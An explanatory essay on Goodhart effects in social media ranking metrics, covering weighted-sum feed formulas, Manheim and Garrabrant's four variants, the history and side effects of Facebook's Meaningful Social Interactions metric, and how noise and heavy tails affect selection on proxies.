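# Four kinds of Goodhart effect in platform metrics of wellbeing, connection and meaning

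## Goals, proxies and four ways a proxy can fail

A Goodhart effect occurs when trying to raise a measure makes it less reliable. Someone wants more of a thing they cannot observe directly, so they pick a number that has so far risen and fallen with it. As they work to raise the number, it stops tracking the thing they want. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in British monetary policy in 1975. On social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, the goal is some benefit to users, such as their wellbeing or their closeness to friends. The proxy is a number that stands in for the goal and that a computer can collect at scale, such as a count of comments, minutes spent or a survey score. The best-documented case is Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions metric, a weighted count of comments, reactions, reshares and messages that became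 the main metric of its News Feed in 2018.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Most people have more posts waiting on Facebook than they can read in one sitting, so the company has to sort them. Meta, which owns Facebook, describes four steps for sorting posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. The system first collects every post the user could see. It then looks up thousands of signals, such as how often the user interacts with the person who posted and how many comments the post already has. From these signals, more than 100 prediction models estimate what the user would do with the post, such as comment on it, share it or linger over it. Finally, the system combines the predictions into one relevance score and sorts the posts by that score.

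The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, and they describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. Engagement means an action by a user on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. X (2026) publishes its own version of the formula:

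score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight X gives that action. The model predicts fifteen actions. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post ranks lower if the model predicts that the user is likely to block its author.

A great deal depends on the weights. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, reproduces Jeff Allen's reading of the ones Twitter published in March 2023: a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 0.5% chance of replying to it and a 1% chance of retweeting it. With the retweet set at 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 + 0.01 = 0.245. A quarrelsome opinion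 that the same reader has only a 4% chance of liking, but a 2% chance of replying to and a 1% chance of retweeting, scores 0.02 + 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.57. The opinion goes above the photo, though the reader is five times as likely to like the photo. (The probabilities are invented, and the weights are history: X released the code of a new system in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).)

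The choice of which actions to count also matters. The 2023 formula apparently left out unintentional behaviour, such as pausing over a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, welcomed the omission because people pause over trash that they would never choose to share. X's 2026 list, however, includes pausing.

Companies rank this way because session length, engagement and return visits represent attention they can sell to advertisers, according to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay. When Facebook and Instagram moved random groups of users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and its members had about 38% fewer impressions (views of an item) per day. Cunningham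 and colleagues, who collect these results, point out that the comparison group in such tests had the full production ranking, which includes many terms besides predicted engagement. The drops therefore reflect the effect of the whole ranking system, and they leave out any effect on the people who write the posts.

Nobody has a settled method for choosing the weights, even when the aim is only to bring users back. A company would need many large, long experiments to try more than a few combinations. It could instead look for patterns in past behaviour, but people who comment a lot differ from those who do not in ways missing from the data.

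### Four levels at which a company can maximise a number

The claim that a platform "maximises comments" could refer to a goal in the chief executive's presentation or to a coefficient in the formula above. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective.

| Level | What the number decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Whether the company or a team has met its overall target | Daily active users, revenue, share of impressions that go to posts breaking the rules |
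| Holdback objective | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months paid off, compared with a holdout (a random group that did not get the new features) | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release one feature, after an experiment of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Value function objective | Which post goes above which | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

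The same number can be used at all four levels or at only one, and the level affects how much optimisation pressure it is under. Managers act on a topline target occasionally, whereas a ranking weight affects the feed every time one of Facebook's more than two billion users opens it. A company can sincerely hold wellbeing as its topline goal while its value function contains only actions.

The levels can also disagree. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer "quality" terms, the parts of the formula that push down material such as clickbait. After one month the group was more active than other users by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%. After two years it was less active. A launch test would probably have found that the quality terms reduced activity, and only a long holdout could show that they eventually increased it.

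### What platforms say they want, and what they count

"Wellbeing" covers several things that may not rise and fall together. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, describe how researchers divide it. One part is mood, where feeling good means having frequent pleasant emotions and few unpleasant ones. Researchers measure it by asking how often and how strongly someone felt happy, sad or angry over some period. Another part is life satisfaction, a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Researchers measure this by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". Psychologists group the two together as subjective wellbeing.

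Meaning in life fits better with the older eudaimonic tradition, in which living well consists in fulfilling one's capacities and is more than feeling pleasant. It is the hardest of these goals to define. Docherty and Biega cite a count of 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing in the literature, with 63 different measures among them. Closeness to others is a different goal again, since an evening of funny clips can improve someone's mood without changing their friendships. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists connection, and community and belonging, as separate values that bear on wellbeing.

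Platforms have measured some of this. In 2018, Facebook asked 100,000 people about their general wellbeing. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but measured general wellbeing did not change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as general wellbeing and life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 157,000 answers in each of two equal groups. A null result from a smaller survey is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

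Fewer measurements of closeness are on record. Facebook has asked users whether News Feed showed them people who were important to them, but that question is about the feed's contents and only indirectly about the friendship. None of the measurements that Cunningham and colleagues collected covers meaning in life, though the word is common in the industry. One of the models Meta lists predicts how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post, which Meta explains as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time viewing.

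There are five main kinds of proxy, including actions, time spent and retention. Actions are the most plentiful. Time spent is formally a type of engagement too, but it is listed separately because a user can spend an hour on a platform without deciding to do anything. Retention is whether people come back, measured in daily active users or sessions. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than a quick tap, which may be one reason some platforms give replies a heavy weight.

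The two remaining kinds are surveys. An item-level survey asks about one post, such as whether it was worth the user's time, while a user-level survey asks about the user's overall experience or attitudes. Wording makes a large difference; several platforms found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. Since only a small fraction of users ever see a survey, a platform that wants to use item-level answers in its ranking has to train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between those predictions and real answers. The ranking formula therefore uses a rough prediction of a survey answer, which is itself a proxy for the post's value.

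Stray and colleagues call long-term wellbeing a major open problem for recommender systems, and they count defining it as part of the problem. Goodhart effects matter in this situation, where a platform can directly observe a great many numbers but none of its several goals.

### Goodhart's sentence and the four variants

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have since applied this sentence so widely that its meaning has perhaps become unclear. Their paper expands and formalizes a 2017 post in which Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms.

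Under their narrow definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the optimiser's goal and the proxy for that goal to collapse. So the relationship must have existed beforehand, and optimisation must have damaged it. "Collapse" is a strong word for the mildest cases, in which the relationship only weakens and the goal still improves, though by less than the proxy.

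In the formal model, a "regulator" faces a set of possible states of the world. It can see each state's value on the metric, M, but not its value on the goal, G. The regulator sets a threshold c and keeps only the states where M is at least c, so raising c selects more strongly for high M.

For example, a town's tourist office might want to send visitors to restaurants with good food. Its staff cannot eat everywhere, so they judge each restaurant by the length of the queue outside, which is a fair guide on ordinary evenings.

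The *regressional* effect arises because selecting for high values of a noisy proxy also selects for noise. The office lists the ten longest queues, and some of them are long only because a tour bus stopped there, so the food at the listed places is good but not as good as you would expect from the queues.

The *extremal* effect arises because the relationship between the proxy and the goal at ordinary values of the proxy no longer holds at extreme ones. A queue of twenty people outside a restaurant usually means good cooking, but a queue of two hundred means that the restaurant was on television or that its kitchen is understaffed.

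In the *causal* effect, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. The office orders restaurants to seat one party at a time, and every queue gets longer while the food stays the same.

In the *adversarial* effect, other agents with goals of their own change their behaviour because of the proxy. Restaurant owners learn how the office makes its list and pay students to stand outside.

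### Selecting and intervening

Manheim and Garrabrant build the taxonomy on the difference between selection and intervention. The tourist office selects when it compares queues and picks some for its list, which leaves the restaurants and their queues unchanged. It intervenes when it orders restaurants to seat guests more slowly, because this changes the queues it was measuring. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, while the causal effect requires an intervention by the regulator. The adversarial effect requires a second agent, who may then produce any of the other three. For example, the owners who hire students raise the proxy without changing the food, as the office did with its seating rule.

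Selection and intervention are easy to confuse on a platform, because ranking does both. It selects among existing posts by picking those with the highest scores, and it intervenes on users by changing what they see and do. Suppose a platform notices that users who comment more feel closer to their friends, so it shows everyone posts that draw comments. Noise in its predictions can cause a regressional effect on the posts it picks. There can also be a causal effect, if the extra comments don't bring anyone closer. To tell which variant is at work, one first has to say whether the proxy describes a post or a person.

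*CHASE* (2026), a study of how content changes when a ranking system is its only target, contrasts its setup with most machine-learning research on Goodhart effects, in which a model learns to exploit the reward that its developers specified. In *CHASE*, outside agents rewrite the material presented to a fixed ranking system, so the whole population of content shifts even though nobody has changed the formula. Creators on a social platform are in the position of those outside agents.

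Several variants often occur together, but they may not all start at the same time. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional first, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. A proxy that works under weak optimisation can therefore still fail under stronger optimisation. This order probably does not apply to platforms unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant are partly thinking of adversaries that arise inside a powerful search process, whereas creators on a social platform have a financial reason to game its metrics from the start, even while optimisation is weak.

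## Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions metric and what it did

### Why Facebook changed its feed

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that News Feed would carry more posts from friends, family and groups and fewer from businesses, brands and media. In a post quoted in Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018), he wrote that watching video or reading news there was too often "just a passive experience". Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained the same day in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. His examples were a friend asking for advice or for tips for a trip, and a news article or video that prompts lots of discussion. Facebook would continue to demote posts that goad people into commenting.

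The stated goal was wellbeing, and Zuckerberg wanted Facebook's products to be "not just fun" but good for people, according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021). A month before the announcement, two of the company's social scientists had acknowledged that passive use can harm people's mood while direct contact with close friends can improve it, as Morris reported in *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (2017). Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) describes a decline during 2017, before the new ranking existed, so a further fall in total time would be weak evidence about what the ranking did.

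Facebook had another reason, falling engagement, which it said less about in public. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, shared with the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts by individuals, such as a paragraph and photo about a dog's death, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the cause.

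These two reasons need not conflict. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, whatever is good for users also keeps them coming back. But a company has to ask its users to find out whether they feel better, while it can count comments directly. Facebook's new metric was a count, although surveys helped to set its weights.

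### The point system

Facebook built the first version of the metric in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which employees asked how to use rigorous research to decide, in that time, how much a like should count relative to a comment. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about what form the interaction took. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

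The team also used experiments in which Facebook gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. It used the results to predict how many original posts people would write after getting that feedback. So the weights reflected partly what users called meaningful and partly what got them to post again, and reviving original posting was one of the company's aims. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society objected that the note didn't mention asking users about the content of their posts and comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that a significant amount of research had led to the metric and that the company had tested it three separate times before launch.

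These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without added text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |
| RSVP to an event | 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz, 15 according to Metz |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were. This number was 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

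Suppose someone posts a photo of a new baby and gets 200 likes, all from friends with a multiplier of 1. The photo earns 200 × 1 = 200 points. A neighbour complains about parking outside the school and gets 10 comments of five words or more, also from friends. The complaint earns 10 × 30 = 300 points. Two neighbours arguing could write all ten comments. If the commenters are strangers to the author, the complaint earns only 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, and it needs 23 comments to overtake the photo.

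Facebook used length to decide whether a comment was significant. "You should be ashamed of yourself" has six different words and would have earned the same 30 points as "Congratulations, she looks just like you".

These points measured interactions that had already happened, but a feed has to rank posts before the user reacts, so Facebook used predictions, as in the weighted sum described earlier. If the ranking weights matched the points, a 1% chance that a user would write a significant comment added 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 to a post's score, as much as a 30% chance of a like. A post that most people scrolled past could rank well if a few of them were expected to write significant comments.

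### What happened to comments, visits and satisfaction

Tests that Facebook ran in August 2018 suggested that the change was helping the business. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments kept falling, but more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz gives a more favorable account, citing an internal review from November 2019 that called the metric "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018 and credited it with more likes and comments between users, more daily users, more revenue and more time spent on News Feed.

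The two accounts of comments may describe the same result, since a feature that slows a decline also produces an increase relative to users without it. The accounts of time spent are harder to reconcile. Hagey and Horwitz refer to time on the whole platform and Metz to time in the feed, so both could be right if people cut their time elsewhere on Facebook by more than they added in the feed. Neither article gives the figures needed to check this.

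The gains also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day, and the 2019 review suggested that more recommended video could make up the loss. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with video. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, told Metz that people in Myanmar treat Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network, so a feed built around friends doesn't match how many of them use it. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, and that ranking public content, which the change had been meant to reduce, would work better.

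The finding most favourable to the metric's stated aim is in a memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe. Content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. Yet when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Both findings can be true, because someone can be glad to see more of their sister's posts and still find the feed as a whole worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that the benefits were smaller than the harm from favouring reshares and comments. They don't say what share of users noticed a decline, so its size is hard to judge.

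*Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 slideshow called "Is Ranking Good?", in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking changes what it means to add a friend. A good ranking system hides posts from friends who have little in common with the user, so accepting another friend has almost no downside. Adding someone then no longer means "I care about you", only that they might share something interesting one day. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the argument applies to ranked feeds in general. But if it is right, a metric that gives extra weight to interactions between friends partly depends on a label that ranking has already made less informative.

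Outsiders could see some of the changes too. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) summarises a report by NewsWhip, a company that tracks how stories perform on social media. Engagement in the first months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. Stories about abortion, religion and guns had risen, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political content. NewsWhip thought the focus on friends and family might have contributed to the growth in engagement, as people shared articles within their networks. Nieman Lab noted that the same stories might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

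### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Many publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned they might. Traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower at BuzzFeed, 12% lower at ABC News and 46% lower at Breitbart than in the previous six months. The posts that still did well were often posts people argued about.

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained about this in an email to a senior Facebook official in the fall of 2018. His example was a list of things nearly all white people are supposedly "guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. Even if only half the comments were long enough to count as significant, those would have earned as many points as 240,000 likes from the same people. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care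 and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He also mentioned junk science, extremely disturbing news and gross images.

BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had a reason to complain about any change that reduced it. But Facebook's own staff took him seriously. A team of data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". In November 2018 a researcher analysed posts linking to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This doesn't establish that hostile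 comments cause clicks, because a provocative headline could produce both, but a publisher looking at its own figures would notice that the two went together. The researcher expected some publishers to act on that, at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in several European countries said that engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. Some parties said they had changed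 their policy positions to ones that did better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

A party has an interest in blaming an algorithm for its own attacks. The Polish figure is also an estimate by the people who wrote the posts, and Hagey and Horwitz could not identify the party because the documents did not include its name. But these parties were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts.

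Outside data are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society increased by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of fall 2017. That period began before MSI did, and a fight over secession would raise tempers however Facebook ranked posts. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study of local parties in the United States, which found that engagement with Republican pages rose significantly on Facebook by the fall of 2018 but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said that the timing matched the algorithm change but that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Brad Parscale, who had a stake in the question as the former head of Donald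 Trump's digital campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's talk of a "healthy" feed was cover for reducing the spread of conservative content. His claim conflicts with the figures for local parties.

### Reshares and "downstream MSI"

Facebook's researchers traced much of the trouble to reshares. They wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices more prominent. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. He argued that these posts often went viral before Facebook could catch the harmful ones.

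The team later focused on a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher for a user if Facebook predicted that other people would comment on or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A user might therefore see a post partly because strangers were likely to respond to it.

An invented example shows how much such a term can matter. Suppose each viewer of a post has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment and a 2% chance of resharing it without text. Ignoring closeness, the post is worth 0.01 × 30 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.4 points per viewer. If each reshare reaches 20 new people who behave in the same way, every viewer brings in 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 further viewers, and the whole chain is worth 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67 points. If the chance of a reshare doubles to 4%, the value per viewer rises only to 0.5, but every viewer now brings in 0.8 further viewers,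 and the chain is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 points. Doubling the chance of a reshare therefore raises the direct score by a quarter but nearly quadruples the total. Facebook's real calculation was surely more complicated, but any formula that adds up predicted reactions along a chain will favour posts that travel far.

In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She told colleagues in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think they could "go broad", and that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

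That condition gave MSI a third role. Facebook was already using it to order posts and to judge whether News Feed was doing well, and now a proposal to correct the metric's side effects could not lower the metric by much. MSI had become a value function, a topline objective and a launch objective, which are three of the four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. A fix that worked by removing angry comment threads would have looked like a loss at each of the three.

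In August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. User surveys had prompted this wider effort to show less politics. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, said the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

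### The weights of emoji reactions

Facebook also revised the points, and the "angry" reaction attracted the most attention. In 2017, before MSI, Facebook had made each of the five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") worth five likes, because choosing an emoji took an extra step and suggested a stronger response. One employee asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of a Washington Post investigation.

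Accounts differ on when Facebook stopped weighting all reactions equally. According to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Facebook cut "angry" to four points in 2018 and left the other reactions at five. Metz writes that Facebook still weighted all reactions equally in December 2019, when an employee complained that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. By September 2020 "angry" was worth 1.5 points, and Facebook told staff that it would fall to zero around 1 October. The final choice had been between 0 and 0.5, and the team asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". By the end of 2020 "haha" and "wow" were worth 1.5 points each, and "love" and "sad" were worth 2.

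Facebook gave every emoji the same weight, and Techdirt objects that press coverage made it sound as if the company had valued anger above happiness. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". With equal weights, "love" contributed more points across the platform in the same proportion, so the formula wasn't designed to promote rage. But a feed ranks posts against each other, and we can't tell from platform-wide totals which political posts rose. In politics, "angry" was the most common reaction in NewsWhip's data, so a weight of five could still help the posts that made people furious.

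When Facebook set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Nieman Lab reports this second-hand, from the Washington Post's reading of the documents, but it is about as close as the record comes to a test of one weight on its own. Techdirt notes that "angry" was the least used emoji reaction, so the steady activity is not very surprising.

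Emoji reactions had never been the largest term in the metric, however. A six-word insult earned as much as six emoji reactions, and angry comments still earned points after the angry emoji stopped earning them. Facebook's staff worked on comments too. The changes planned for October 2020 filtered out deleted and single-character comments, and one document listed by Cameron and colleagues describes a plan to exclude bullying and engagement bait from the metric.

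### What Facebook said in its defence

Nearly all of this comes from one leak. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that Haugen shared more than 1,300 documents and that Zuckerberg suggested they were cherry-picked to give a misleading picture. Hagey and Horwitz agree with Metz about most of what happened, but they all worked from the same material, so their accounts don't independently confirm each other. Readers can now check some of the story in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, where Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list the documents they have published after expert review, including several notes on MSI and the report on political parties. The memos also record what employees believed, and a team whose job is to find harmful content will naturally write more about harm than about pleasant conversations.

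Facebook defended the change in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in the autumn of 2021, arguing that its ranking could not explain polarisation in society. Polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media, and it had fallen in some countries where many people use social media. Divisive content also circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking. These are reasonable points against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address the narrower complaint that MSI favoured divisive posts over the friendly exchanges it was named after. Facebook conceded a little on that complaint in the memo, saying that everyone has a "rogue uncle" and that users had become more likely to come across his posts.

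Facebook also justified the change on grounds of wellbeing. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* said that research shows meaningful engagement with friends and family on Facebook to be "better for people’s well-being than the alternative". That research was the reason for making the change. Testing whether the change worked would require comparing the wellbeing of people who got the new feed with that of people who didn't, and neither the memo nor the statement cites such a comparison. The internal results described by Hagey and Horwitz and by Metz concern comments, daily users, revenue, time and the perceived quality of the feed. They show that many users thought their feeds had become worse, but not that those users were less happy or less close to their friends. Any effect on general wellbeing would probably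 have been too small to detect without a very large survey.

In 2018, Zuckerberg introduced meaningful interaction as the alternative to passive viewing. Meta still uses the term, but the meaningful interaction that its ranking models predict now includes time spent viewing, so a user can add to the prediction just by watching.

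## Regressional effects: noise in measures of satisfaction

A post can get many comments without anyone enjoying it, so many platforms also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on were already using item-level surveys. One advantage of surveys is that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small group of very active users produces most likes and comments. But people tap the wrong button or answer in a bad mood, and the models that predict everyone else's answers are sometimes wrong too. A platform that picks the posts with the best predicted answers will pick some of them because of these errors.

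### How much of the gain is real

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional effect with one equation:

M = G + noise

M and G are again the values on the proxy and the goal, here for a single post, and the noise is a bell-shaped random error that has nothing to do with G. Assume that G is also bell-shaped, and measure everything as a distance from the average. Write V(G) and V(noise) for the two variances, which describe how widely each quantity is spread. The expected goal of a post that scores m is then

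m × V(G) / (V(G) + V(noise))

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal. In standard units, where we divide each quantity by its own standard deviation, the square root of that fraction takes its place. This square root is also the correlation between the proxy and the goal. For any group of posts selected on the proxy alone, then:

average goal = correlation × average proxy score

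One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, though higher correlations are possible in some cases. The table applies the formula to that 0.2 figure. Its last column also assumes a correlation of 0.5, made up for illustration, between survey answers and a post's effect on the user's wellbeing.

| Posts selected | Average predicted answer | Average actual answer | Average effect on wellbeing |
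|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

All values are in standard deviations above the average post. Users would rate the posts the platform picked 0.53 standard deviations above average, which is about the 70th percentile, although someone who saw only the predictions would think the platform had found the best post in every hundred.

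The gain in wellbeing is half as large because the model mispredicts answers, and the answers themselves are an imperfect guide to wellbeing. If the two kinds of error are independent, the correlations multiply, so the prediction's correlation with wellbeing is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Selection also weakens the correlation, which makes this a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Among the top 1% of posts, predictions are all high and close together, so their correlation with actual answers drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. The predictions are therefore least informative about the posts that people see.

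Still, every column of the table rises from top to bottom. Tightening the selection from 1% to 0.1% raises the predicted answer by 0.70 and the actual answer by only 0.14. When the noise is well behaved, selecting harder produces a smaller gain than the proxy indicates, but it does no harm.

The figure of 0.2 may also slightly understate how well the models predict users' opinions, because a single tap on a survey is a noisy record of what someone thinks. If taps correlated 0.7 with users' considered opinions, a prediction that correlates 0.2 with taps would correlate 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, with the opinions (again assuming independent errors).

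### When the noise has heavy tails

Very large errors are rare enough to ignore if errors follow a bell curve, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they occur often enough to matter, as very high incomes do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of hard selection depends on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are.

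In their central case, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the noise follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold on the proxy goes up, the average goal first rises, then falls sharply back to what it would be without selection.

A simpler example shows the same pattern. Suppose the quality of posts is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a platform measures it perfectly, except that a fault adds 50 points to the scores of one post in every 1,000, chosen at random. Nine out of ten posts in the top 1% by measured score are then excellent, and the average quality is about 9.5. The top 0.1% consists entirely of posts affected by the fault, and their average quality is 5, the same as the average for all posts.

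Heavy-tailed noise isn't always a problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has a heavier tail than the noise, the proxy remains an excellent guide however hard one selects, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extremely good post than from a large error. If the noise is independent of the goal, the selected posts are at worst average in their main example. They had to let the noise depend on the goal, with the largest errors where the goal is worst, to make selection do unlimited harm.

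In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study that kind of dependence and sort the possible outcomes into four classes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the proxy gets harder |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
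| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The survey example above is benign, and with bell curves it stays benign even if the errors are correlated with the goal, as long as the proxy and the goal are positively correlated overall. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal has a light tail, while the errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest when the goal is low. A very high score is then a sign of a bad item, and the goal falls towards zero. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter, so how the errors and the goal are linked can matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

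Survey answers are fairly safe from this problem because a scale from 1 to 5 limits how extreme they can be. Predicted probabilities are limited too, since they can't exceed 1. Counts have no such limit, and a viral post can collect thousands of times as many comments as an ordinary one, so there is more reason to worry about heavy tails in a metric like MSI than in a survey.

### Errors that do not average out

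El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users slowly come to want whatever it has been showing them. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each one with a measure that underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across all versions, the measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, four times the figure for survey predictions. Yet the version that scored best on the measure had a true score of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They don't offer this as compelling evidence about real platforms. The error in their measure came from a wrong assumption about users, so repeating the measurement would not have removed it.

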